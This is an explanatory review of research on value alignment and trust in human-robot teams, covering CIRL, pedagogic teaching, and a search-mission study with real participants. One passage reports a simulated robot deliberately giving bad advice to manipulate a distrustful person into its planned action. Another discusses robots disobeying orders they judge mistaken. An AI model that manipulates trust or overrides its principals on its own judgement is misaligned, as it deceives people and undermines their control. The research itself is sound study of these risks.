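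In the second half of the game, commanders who received full explanations knew the scouts' weights better than those who received brief ones (p between 0.019 and 0.031). The scouts, however, learned no more from the full-explanation group than from the brief-explanation group. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the commanders may have had no attention to spare for the extra detail when choosing their answers, or that accepting and rejecting is too coarse a form of feedback to convey what they had understood.

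In the paper, the scouts' scores for matching the user's values levelled off about 25% of the way into the game, after about four rounds, but the ranking they had settled on was still partly wrong. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.4 or 0.5 means that the scouts had 70% or 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order. In the proposal-only group they had 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The users' scores for judging the robots' values levelled off about halfway through the game. BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, a news page from the Beijing institute where several of the researchers worked, reports these as the points when the robots aligned with the user's values and users had accurate perceptions of the robots' values, but a score can level off well short of 1.

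The paper's discussion also says that the scouts' values had not converged in the first half of the game. Both statements can be true if the ranking settled early while the sizes of the weights kept changing, a change τ would not detect.

The halfway figure for commanders applies only to the group with full explanations, and it counts rounds rather than minutes. Those participants took about two minutes per round, compared with 82 seconds in the brief-explanation group. If rounds were evenly spaced, the full-explanation group reached the halfway point after about 16 minutes and the brief-explanation group reached the three-quarter point after about 17, so full explanations saved rounds but hardly any time. These times include answering the researchers' questions, so they are only a rough guide to how long a working team would need. Yuan and colleagues also don't describe any deadline for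 the commander's answers. Time was one of the goals the scouts pursued on the map, but a commander who gave it a high weight could still take as long as she liked to answer.

Participants also said how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts were to cause harm. These measures of trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, even though alignment did. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so participants had little reason to distrust them.

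### Convergence is not a score

Yuan and colleagues report no comparison of how well the teams played. The game's screen showed running scores for the individual goals, but the published results cover only trust, length of play, and how closely the values matched. The researchers list the effect of alignment on task performance as future work. They start from the premise that misaligned values could undermine group performance, and the experiment neither supports nor contradicts it.

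Scouts that know the commander's weights should do better, since the score uses those weights, but τ does not show by how much. Suppose the weights are 0.70 on time, 0.15 on devices, 0.10 on exploration and 0.05 on resources. One team of scouts ranks time first but has the other three goals in reverse order. Another has those three in the right order but ranks time last. Each team orders three of the six pairs of goals correctly, so both have a τ of 0. The first team would still hurry to the destination, as the commander wants, while the second would take detours to investigate devices. Four of the seven sets of weights had a dominant goal, so performance probably depended heavily on whether the scouts identified that goal.

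The commander could also protect the score from a poor estimate by rejecting bad routes. The study could not measure the effect of alignment because it had no comparison group of scouts that kept wrong weights throughout.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The scouts' method builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their choices, usually assuming that those choices are optimal or close to it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using this approach for value alignment. First, a robot that watches a person make coffee might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself, when its goal should be for the person to have coffee. This is easy to fix by making the person's reward the robot's permanent objective. The second problem is harder, because doing a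 task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are.

Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ. Only the human knows θ, which can be a list of goal weights. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible value of θ, and updates it as the human acts. Both players gain when the robot understands θ, so they have a reason to teach and learn even though the reward doesn't include teaching or learning as separate goals.

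Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show how this changes behaviour. The person puts weight θ on paperclips and 1 − θ on staples. She first makes two items in any combination while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 points, because one item of each kind is worth only 1.00. A robot that expects her to act this way, and initially treats every θ as equally likely, would infer from the two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It would act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 points by her weights. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 points, but the robot infers that her weights are about equal and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 points, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

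Her best policy is to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples (two of hers and 90 of the robot's) are worth exactly as much as 51 of each item. If she demonstrated only her own best action, she would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. The example shows that acting as an expert is not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects expert behaviour.

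A simulation with no human participants gave the same result on a larger scale. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then acted alone from a random starting point. Expert demonstrations went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while teaching demonstrations also visited other rewarding places. Across 500 random sets of reward weights, with either three or ten features, the robots lost less reward after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones (p < 0.0001).

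Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best pair of strategies needs to depend only on the state of the world and the robot's current belief about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information. But the solution assumes that the players can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, as if someone could program both of them. The researchers call this "clearly infeasible in reality".

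### Teaching through ordinary actions

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational human in CIRL with a model from psychology. Their human is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always do so, and a number β sets how reliable she is. She is pedagogic, meaning that she considers what the robot will learn from each action. The robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets her actions assuming that she does this. Her best way of acting and the robot's best way of interpreting her actions depend on each other, so Fisac and colleagues solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the task.

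Their test case is a kitchen called ChefWorld. A person wants soup, but the robot initially thinks she wants salad, which, unlike soup, needs spinach. On the second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not infer from this that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so she must want soup. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which develops a faster way to solve these games, describes similar behaviour in its own cooking example. There, waiting achieves nothing by itself but is less likely to confuse the robot than choosing an ingredient.

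With four possible recipes, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often the team would cook the right meal:

| How reliably the human chooses well | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic-pedagogic solution |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Unlike the scout experiment, this result is about performance, and it shows that understanding a person's goal can make a large difference when the team scores only by finishing the right recipe. However, the people are simulated and behave exactly as the robot's model predicts. The comparison also changes both players at once, because the human in the middle column ignores what the robot might learn from her. So the table does not separate the benefit of a human who teaches from the benefit of a robot that expects to be taught.

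More than one pair of rules can also fit each other. If a person can press a blue or red button to request a blue or red object, matching the colours works, but so does swapping them, if both players swap. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, and Fisac and colleagues leave giving robots the same ability to later work. Scale is another difficulty. Their examples have two or four recipes, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) targets a building task similar to the video game Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

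### Whether people really teach

The scouts apply the same idea when they interpret a commander's answers as chosen to teach them. This interpretation helps only if commanders do choose their answers that way, and Milli and Dragan (2019) give reasons for caution in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. They compare a literal robot, which assumes a person is just doing the task, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching.

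In one example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a person who is just walking takes either route equally often, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot thinks grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero, since a teacher would have taken the grass if it were allowed. If the person was in fact just walking, the pedagogic robot has become certain on weak evidence. A literal robot that watches a teacher only learns less than it could.

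Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic robot paired with a person who isn't teaching never does better than a literal robot paired with a person who is. This holds in any game where the two players share a payoff, as long as the robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects and the person's teaching helps a literal robot.

They then tested both robots on the behaviour of 60 people from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. The participants moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or dangerous. Some only had to score points. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and also earned a bonus for the learner's points. The robots had to identify which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was true. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were not teaching. But even with people trying to teach,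 it did no better than the literal robot. Milli and Dragan think this is because people differ in how much they teach, and they found some evidence for this. Letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was did not help.

Yuan and colleagues assume that commanders give helpful feedback intended to teach, and they cite Ho and colleagues in support. But the reanalysis shows that a robot does not necessarily learn more by assuming that people are teaching, even though they sometimes are. The assumption may still have helped the scouts, because accepting or rejecting a route is different from demonstrating one. However, the scouts in all three groups read feedback both literally and as teaching. Without a group whose scouts used only the literal reading, the results cannot show which reading helped the scouts learn.

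### When the person has to guess what the robot believes

Teaching is easier for someone who knows what the learner already thinks. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person can calculate the robot's belief or infer it from its behaviour, with some error that they model as noise in her choices. The scout experiment suggests that this assumption is optimistic, since commanders who saw only the scouts' proposals did not get better at judging the scouts' weights. Li, Shi and colleagues try to do without it in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (AAAI 2026). In their model, the person estimates the robot's belief and chooses her actions based on that estimate.

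The estimate comes from a particle filter, which tracks something hidden by keeping many guesses about it. The simulated person starts with 100 guesses about what the robot believes. After each turn, she updates every guess to reflect what the robot would have learned from the latest actions. She then gives more weight to the guesses that best predict what the robot just did, and replaces poor guesses with copies of good ones. In the soup example, a robot that starts to purée tomatoes probably doesn't believe she wants salad, so guesses in which it is sure of salad would soon disappear.

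The change affects the simulated person more than the robot. When the robot makes decisions and updates its belief, Li and colleagues let it assume that her estimate of that belief is correct, reasoning that the two will eventually converge. Until then, a robot working with a real person who had misjudged its belief would still misinterpret her actions.

Li and colleagues compared their method with three others, two of them based on *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update*. They tested the methods in a version of ChefWorld and on a grid where both players collect rewards, and ran every experiment ten times. With their method, the robots put more probability on the person's true preference in ChefWorld and came closer to her true values on the grid. In the larger kitchens, with eight or ten recipes, they also earned the highest average reward.

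The people in these tests were all simulated, and they behaved differently depending on the method. If a method included a joint value for the two players' actions, the simulated person used that value to choose her action. Otherwise she used her own value and ignored the robot's actions. Part of the advantage may therefore come from giving the robot a more helpful partner.

A further test varied β, a measure of how reliably the person chose good actions. The researchers started her with a random estimate of the robot's belief and measured how long it took to become accurate. It took about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. At β = 0.5, her actions were so erratic that her estimate never became accurate. However, the robot learned her true preference better at β = 5 than at β = 10. Li and colleagues think this is because a highly rational person takes fewer of the actions that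 teach the robot. They conclude that knowing what the robot believes does not guarantee that the robot will learn what the person wants. Even the shortest of these times, 80 steps, is much longer than the roughly 16 rounds that commanders had in the scout game.

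## A simulated search mission: when different weights cost trust

In the scout game, the robots act and the person approves or rejects their plans. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reverses these roles in a simulation where a robot advises a soldier, who makes every decision as she searches one building after another for threats. At each building she faces the same choice as in the earlier building-entry example, and she again loses 10 points for an injury and 10 for the delay. The protection is now an armoured vehicle, which she has to send for and wait for.

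The soldier and the robot each have their own safety weight. Yuan and colleagues treated the commander's weights as the true ones, but Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) treat neither party's reward function as the true one in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*. The simulation tests how a difference between the two affects the soldier's trust.

### Trust, choice and advice

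Trust is a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Average trust is α/(α + β). After each building, the model compares the advised action with the alternative, using the soldier's weights and whether a threat was actually present. If the advised action was at least as good, α rises by a fixed amount, vˢ; otherwise, β rises by another fixed amount, vᶠ.

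*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a similar mission and set these steps at 10 and 20, because a machine's failures affect trust more than its successes do. With α at 100 and β at 50, average trust is 0.67. One piece of good advice raises it to 0.69, and one piece of bad advice lowers it to 0.59. For the 2024 simulation, Bhat and colleagues took each soldier's starting values and steps from *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), which had fitted them to real people.

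The soldier follows the advice with probability t, her current trust. Otherwise she decides for herself, usually in favour of the act with the higher expected reward by her own weights. The probability that she does what the robot advised is

P(advised act) = t + (1 − t) × p, where

p = exp(κR) / [exp(κR) + exp(κR′)].

R is her expected reward from the advised act, and R′ is her expected reward from the other one. The rationality coefficient κ determines how consistently she picks the better act, as β did for the scouts' commander. Bhat and colleagues set κ to 1.

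Suppose her safety weight is 0.7, the chance of a threat is 0.7, and the robot advises against using the vehicle. As in the building entry, she loses 4.9 points on average if she goes in without it and 3.0 if she uses it. Deciding for herself, she would go in unprotected only 13% of the time. The robot's advice raises this to 57% if her trust is 0.5, but only to 22% if her trust is 0.1. Lower trust makes her less likely to follow advice that doesn't suit her, so a fall in trust doesn't necessarily reduce performance.

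The robot plans with this model of the soldier. For each possible piece of advice, it adds the reward it expects at the current building, calculated with its own weights, to the discounted value of the trust it would have at later buildings. Trust has value because a soldier who trusts the robot more follows more of its advice. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a similar planner for a robot that clears a table while a person watches and can intervene. People's trust gradually rose as they saw the robot succeed and fell when it failed.

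### What a refusal reveals

The robot has to estimate the soldier's safety weight, so it keeps a probability for each value the weight could have. After each of her choices, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a soldier with that weight would have made the same choice, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This method is called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The robot's estimate of her weight is the mean of the updated distribution.

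Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two weights, 0.3 and 0.7. Trust is 0.5, κ is 1, the chance of a threat is 0.7, and the robot again advises against using the vehicle.

| Soldier's safety weight | Belief before | Chance she refuses | Belief after a refusal | Chance she accepts | Belief after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.64 |
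| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.435 | 0.99 | 0.565 | 0.36 |

A refusal almost rules out a weight of 0.3, because a soldier with that weight would refuse only if she both set the advice aside and then misjudged her own interests, which happens about four times in a thousand. An acceptance is much weaker evidence, because a soldier at 0.7 also accepts more than half the time, mostly out of trust. The scouts' formula for acceptance had no term for trust, so they treated every acceptance as approval of the route.

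The more the soldier trusts the robot, the less the robot learns when she accepts its advice. At a trust level of 0.9, an acceptance lowers its belief in 0.7 only from 0.50 to 0.48. A refusal is as informative as before, because trust reduces the chance of refusing by the same factor for both kinds of soldier. A highly trusted robot could therefore give unsuitable advice for some time before detecting the problem.

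In the simulation, the adaptive robot starts with every weight between 0 and 1 equally likely, which gives an estimate of 0.50. The same refusal raises that estimate to about 0.78, while an acceptance at a trust level of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.43. At this threat level, the refusal raises the estimate past the threshold at which the weights favor the vehicle.

### Where trust falls

Bhat and colleagues ran the simulation with many pairs of weights at two threat levels, with threats in about 30% or about 70% of buildings, and recorded the soldier's trust at the end of the mission. Trust was high when the soldier and robot had roughly similar weights, whether both were cautious or both were willing to take risks. It could become very low when a cautious soldier had a risk-taking robot, or the reverse. The difference was much larger at the higher threat level. With few threats, even a robot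 with very different weights kept most of the soldier's trust.

The rule for judging advice explains most of this pattern. If there is no threat, the vehicle has only caused a delay, so almost any soldier will judge that going straight in was right. If there is a threat, the delay counts for 10 × (1 − w) against using the vehicle and the protection counts for 10 × w in favor, where w is the soldier's safety weight. She will then judge that using the vehicle was right if w is at least 0.5. Her verdicts therefore depend only on which side of 0.5 her weight falls.

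The robot has to advise her before anyone knows whether there is a threat, so it relies on a drone's scan, which reads around 0.1 when there is no threat and around 0.9 when there is one. If the robot treats the reading as the probability of a threat, it recommends the vehicle at a reading of 0.9 only if its safety weight is above 0.53, and at a reading of 0.1 only if that weight is above 0.91. The table assumes that every reading is exactly 0.1 or 0.9, and that the robot recommends whatever its own weights favour, without considering the effect on future trust.

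| Safety weight (soldier / robot) | When the robot recommends the vehicle | Advice that looks wrong, threats in 30% of buildings | Advice that looks wrong, threats in 70% of buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.3 | Never | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | At a reading of 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | Never | 30% | 70% |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | At a reading of 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.95 / 0.95 | Always | 70% | 30% |

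In the two mismatched pairs with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the advice looks wrong in every building that contains a threat and in no others. With steps of 10 and 20, trust would settle near 0.54 if 30% of the advice looked wrong and near 0.18 if 70% did.

"High risk" in this result therefore means more frequent threats, not more dangerous ones, since the penalty for an injury is always 10 points. The size of a mistake doesn't affect trust either, because advice slightly worse than the alternative adds as much to β as disastrous advice. The size of the gap between the weights also doesn't matter much. A soldier with a weight of 0.45 and a robot at 0.55 would see as much bad advice as a soldier at 0.1 with a robot at 0.8, while a soldier at 0.6 with a robot at 0.9 would see none.

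Bhat and colleagues then compared the adaptive robot, which uses its estimate of the soldier's weights as its own, with a robot whose safety weight stays at 0.5. Soldiers with a safety weight below 0.5 ended with about the same trust in either robot, while those above 0.5 ended with more trust in the adaptive one. This benefit grew as threats became more common, because a soldier with a weight of 0.7 lost trust in the fixed robot but kept high trust in the adaptive one.

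The fixed robot's weight of 0.5 affects this comparison. A robot with this seemingly neutral weight never recommends the vehicle, because the delay is certain and the injury is only possible. By the simplified rule above, a fixed robot at 0.7 would have satisfied every soldier whose weight was above 0.5 without learning anything. How much a team gains from adaptation therefore depends on how good the designer's first guess was. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) varied that guess in tests with people.

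### Two cautious partners who fall out

When both parties were extremely cautious, trust was generally very low even though their weights matched. Bhat and colleagues explain that the robot plans using expected outcomes, while the soldier judges the outcomes observed.

Suppose the soldier and the robot both have a safety weight of 0.95, and ten buildings each have a 10% chance of a threat. Using the vehicle every time loses 5 points in total, while going straight in every time loses 9.5 on average, because one injury is expected. The robot therefore recommends the vehicle, as the soldier would if she worked it out from her own weights. But nine of the ten buildings will probably be empty, and after each of those the soldier concludes that she waited for nothing and trusts the robot less.

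She may also have a better reason for her distrust. The simulation sets whether there is a threat before it generates the scan's reading, so a reading of 0.1 need not mean a 10% chance of a threat. If the readings for safe and dangerous buildings hardly overlap, almost every building with a reading of 0.1 is safe. Using the vehicle there would then waste time even for someone who cares a great deal about safety, and the robot would be wrong to treat the reading as a probability.

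### Obeying, matching and the middle ground

Bhat and colleagues conclude that a complete match may not always be best, especially with an extremely cautious person, and suggest looking for a middle ground. They say that a complete match could cost performance as well as trust, although all the simulation results they report concern trust. They also point out that a person's own values may not be the best ones for the task, citing, among others, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*

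Milli and colleagues study a human who knows the correct weights but sometimes gives a poor order. One robot obeys every order. Another estimates the weights from all the orders so far and does what is best by that estimate, even if that means disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that the second robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, provided its model of the human is right and it acts on the average of its updated beliefs. It does better unless the human is perfectly rational, because it can learn what the human wants from many orders even if some are mistakes.

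In the simulations, each round offered ten actions described by ten features, and the human's weights on the features were random. The inferring robot's advantage grew over time as it obeyed less often, until it followed only optimal orders. With a less rational human, the advantage was eventually larger because she made more mistakes for the robot to correct, but it took longer to reach because her erratic orders were weaker evidence of her weights.

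These results support disobeying some orders, but they don't support matching the human's weights only partially. The inferring robot disobeys to serve the human's weights better than her own orders do. In the search mission, such a robot would keep recommending the vehicle to the very cautious soldier, no matter how much trust it lost.

An incomplete model of the human is a better reason for restraint. When the simulated robot's model left out some of the features the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose the soldier avoids the vehicle partly because its engine would warn people in the next building. A robot that considers only injury and delay would infer from her refusals that she cares little about safety. Extra, irrelevant features did less harm. With them, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right features,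 but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

A robot can also be wrong about how rational the human is. This error can mislead a robot that combines the human's orders with prior beliefs, as the one in the search mission does. It has no effect on a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate (the weights that make the orders most probable), because it scales all the estimated weights equally, which leaves the best act unchanged.

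To detect missing features, Milli and colleagues had a robot obey the first ten orders and check, for each one, whether the weights inferred from that order alone would have led it to the same act. With a complete list of features, some set of weights should nearly always explain a single order, so frequent failures suggest that features are missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing and equally well when none were. Its approach is a middle course between obeying orders and acting on inferred weights.

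A partial match could still help build trust. By the simplified rule, a robot at 0.7 would never give the soldier at 0.95 advice that looked wrong, while a robot at 0.95 would do so in every building without a threat. However, if a reading of 0.1 means a 10% chance of a threat, the robot at 0.7 would advise her to enter unprotected, with an expected loss of 0.95 points, when using the vehicle would lose her 0.5. She would trust this robot more but do worse by her own weights. A designer could instead keep the full match and show her the total losses over many buildings, so that she judges the advice by more than the last result. Bhat and colleagues did not simulate either option.

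### What the model assumes about people

The model almost guarantees a link between matching weights and trust. The soldier judges advice by her own weights, so a robot that uses those weights will usually give advice she approves of. The exception for very cautious partners depends on the assumption that she judges advice only by its outcome. If she judged it by its expected reward, a robot with her weights and information could not lose her trust.

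Some evidence suggests that people judge advice by its outcomes. In the 2022 experiment, 45 people each searched 100 buildings and rated their trust after every one. A typical participant's trust rose after advice that turned out well and fell after advice that didn't. The model predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was less accurate for people whose trust changed rapidly, whom Bhat and colleagues call "oscillators". The experiment did not estimate each person's goal weights, so it did not test whether people judge advice by those weights.

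How people act when they distrust advice also matters. Guo and colleagues compared people who then fall back on their own judgement with people who do the opposite of what the robot says, running each version of a 15-building mission 10,000 times. When an accurate robot planned for a person who would use her own judgement, and trust started at 0.33, teams averaged −711 points if she did so and −878 if she was the kind who did the opposite. A robot that planned for a person who would do the opposite sometimes gave bad advice on purpose, because once trust was low enough, it could get the action it had planned by recommending the other one. Rewarding the robot for gaining trust mostly stopped this, but when trust started low and the person really was the kind who did the opposite, the average score fell from −768 to −833.

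The 2024 simulation assumes the first kind of person. Bhat and colleagues adopted this assumption in 2023 and said that it removes the incentive to manipulate trust as long as the human's and robot's values are aligned. Their claim doesn't cover what a robot would do if its weights differed from the human's, and the simulation found low trust in those pairs.

The model also assumes that a soldier who decides for herself goes by expected reward, with some noise. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) tested a similar assumption with people who stacked cups alongside a robot. Most preferred a stable tower with a guaranteed reward, although an unstable one was worth more on average. A robot that assumed noisy expected reward wrongly predicted that they would build the unstable tower, and got in their way. In the search mission, the robot would mistake a soldier who simply dislikes gambling for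 one with a high safety weight.

Later work treats attitude to risk as something for the robot to learn. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, found in simulation that agents coordinate better when they model their partner's attitude to risk than when they assume a rational partner. In a related study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), researchers trained one robot for risk-averse partners and another for risk-seeking ones, then gave some partners the matching robot and others the mismatched one. Mismatched teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, both with simulated partners and with people. The researchers also conclude that a mismatch damages trust, but they base this partly on the team's worse performance, so the trust finding is not fully independent of the performance results.

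## The search mission with 54 people: more trust, no measurable gain in score

The simulated soldier lost trust in a robot with different weights because, in the model, she judged its advice by her own weights. Real people may judge advice differently, and the simulation results did not include the team's score. Bhat and Shi put 54 University of Michigan students in the soldier's place, 30 in one experiment and 24 in another, and measured both trust and score.

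### Forty sites and three advisers

In each mission, participants searched 40 sites in a virtual town for gunmen. Before each site, the screen showed a drone's estimate of the chance of a threat, the average search time with and without the armoured vehicle, and the robot's recommendation. The participant then decided whether to send for the vehicle. Sending for it took about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points. After each site, participants saw whether there had been a threat and moved a slider to show how much they trusted the recommendations.

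Each person played three missions, each with a different robot. The *non-learner* assumed that the person's weights were the same as its own. The *non-adaptive learner* inferred the person's weights from her choices and used them to predict her trust and decisions, but still based its recommendations on its own fixed weights. The *adaptive learner* inferred the person's weights and adopted them. The researchers varied the order of the robots between participants so that practice would not favour any of them.

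The non-adaptive learner is a useful comparison because it learns a person's priorities without adopting them. If knowing those priorities were enough for a robot to give welcome advice, this learner should do better than the non-learner.

The two experiments differed in the robots' prior, their starting assumption about a person's weights. For the first experiment, Bhat and Shi ran their learning method on the choices of the 45 people in the group's 2022 experiment and averaged the results to get an "informed" prior, which favoured saving health. In the second experiment, the prior made every weight between 0 and 1 equally likely.

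Bhat and Shi do not give the fixed weights of the two robots that did not adapt. In the second experiment, the value was almost certainly 0.5, because Bhat and colleagues write in an earlier paper on the same design that the uniform prior also set the non-adapting robots' weights. The mean of that prior is 0.5, as in the simulation. In the first experiment, the fixed weights probably came from the informed prior, which would put the weight on health above 0.5.

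The team's score combined the two goals using the participant's own weights:

score = w × (% of health left) + (1 − w) × (% of time left).

Here w is the weight on health that the participant chose with a slider before the mission. Someone with a weight of 0.7 who finished with 60% of her health and 30% of her time left would score 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51.

The table gives the averages. An asterisk marks a measure on which the three robots in that experiment differed significantly.

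| Measure | Informed prior: non-learner | Informed prior: non-adaptive learner | Informed prior: adaptive learner | Uniform prior: non-learner | Uniform prior: non-adaptive learner | Uniform prior: adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42* | 0.45* | 0.65* |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33* | 0.35* | 0.64* |
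| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 34.5* | 35.0* | 60.6* |
| Sites where the person did what the robot advised (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2* | 28.7* | 35.6* |
| Intention to rely on the robot (seven-point scale) | 4.34* | 4.10* | 3.70* | 2.16* | 2.38* | 3.58* |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2* | 39.8* | 31.1* |
| Team score | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

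### With a good first guess, little left to learn

In the first experiment, participants followed the robot's advice at about 36 of the 40 sites whichever of the three robots they had, and average trust hardly varied. Bhat and Shi think the prior was already so close to people's weights that the adaptive learner had almost nothing to correct. The prior did come from similar students playing an earlier version of the same game.

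The only significant difference was that participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (3.70 against 4.34, p = 0.012). Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments made the robot less predictable, and that people value predictability in a teammate. The difference could also be due to chance, since it was the only significant one among seven measures. A poorer match with people's choices is unlikely to explain it, because agreement with the two robots was practically identical. The adaptive learner scored 5.6 points lower than the non-learner, but the scores of the three robots did not differ significantly (p = 0.136).

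### With no first guess, a large gain in trust

Adaptation mattered much more when the robots started with a uniform prior. Average trust in the adaptive learner was 0.65, compared with 0.42 in the non-learner and 0.45 in the non-adaptive learner. By the end of the mission, trust in the non-learner had fallen to 0.33, while trust in the adaptive learner was 0.64. Participants also agreed with the adaptive learner at about seven more sites per mission.

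The non-adaptive learner, which estimated participants' weights but kept acting on its own, did hardly any better than the non-learner, with no benefit to participants that the experiment could detect. However, it used the estimate only in its own planning and never showed it to participants, so the result does not show what would happen if a robot told people that its priorities differed from theirs.

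Workload was lower with the adaptive learner, and participants felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. These findings overlap, because frustration and perceived performance are each single questions on NASA-TLX and both contribute to its workload score. The differences in perceived performance were only just significant (p = 0.044 against the non-learner and 0.037 against the non-adaptive learner).

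The score rose from 45.9 with the non-learner to 49.1 with the non-adaptive learner and 51.6 with the adaptive learner, but these differences were not significant. Bhat and Shi overstate this result when they write that the adaptive learner maintained "the same objective team performance", because failing to find a difference does not establish that performance was the same. The University of Michigan overstated it in the other direction in a 2024 press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, which called the study the first to demonstrate improvements in both trust and team performance. In the same release, Bhat lists the benefits as higher trust and reliance, lower workload and higher *perceived* performance.

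### Why the score did not move

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 14 to 19 points. The precision of a comparison between two robots also depends on how closely each person's scores correlated across missions, which Bhat and Shi do not report. If the correlation was 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the adaptive learner's advantage over the non-learner would run from about −2 to 13 points. An experiment with 24 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the true gain only if it were more than 10 points. People who felt they had done better with the adaptive learner may have been right.

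Scoring each mission with the participant's own weights adds more noise. Participants set the slider again before each mission, so the same result could earn different scores. Someone who finished two missions with 70% of her health and 20% of her time left would score 55 with a weight of 0.7 on health and 60 with a weight of 0.8. That 5-point difference is almost as large as the average effect of changing the robot. Bhat and Shi could have removed this noise by also reporting health and time separately, or by applying one set of weights to all three missions.

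Scoring people by their own weights still makes sense, because participants were told only to save both health and time, with no outside rule for balancing the two. But the robots inferred weights from participants' choices, while the score used weights participants set with a slider, and people do not always act on the priorities they state. A robot could therefore have adapted well to how someone played without much improving a score based on her stated priorities. The published results do not compare the inferred weights with the stated ones.

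Bhat and colleagues offer another explanation in the book chapter that contains the simulation. They think the screen usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves, so participants made much the same choices with all three robots. On this account, the adaptive learner won more agreement because its advice moved towards what people were already doing, which can raise trust without changing the score.

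Unlike the participants, the robots had the probability of a threat at each site before the drone scanned it. The researchers withheld this information from participants so that the robots and participants would depend on each other. But if the scans were as clear as in the simulation, the information would rarely have changed the best choice.

A person with the final say can protect a team from very bad advice. According to the chapter, participants in the second experiment had 25 minutes for each mission, and 23 of the 40 sites contained threats. Each deployment of the vehicle therefore used 1% of the time, and each unprotected threat took 5% of the soldier's health, assuming the soldier started with 100 points. A participant who gave health a weight of 0.7 would lose 0.3 points for each deployment and 3.5 points for each unprotected threat. She would lose 6.9 points if she used the vehicle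 at exactly the 23 dangerous sites. If she never used it, she would lose all 70 points available for health, because the soldier's health would run out at the twentieth threat.

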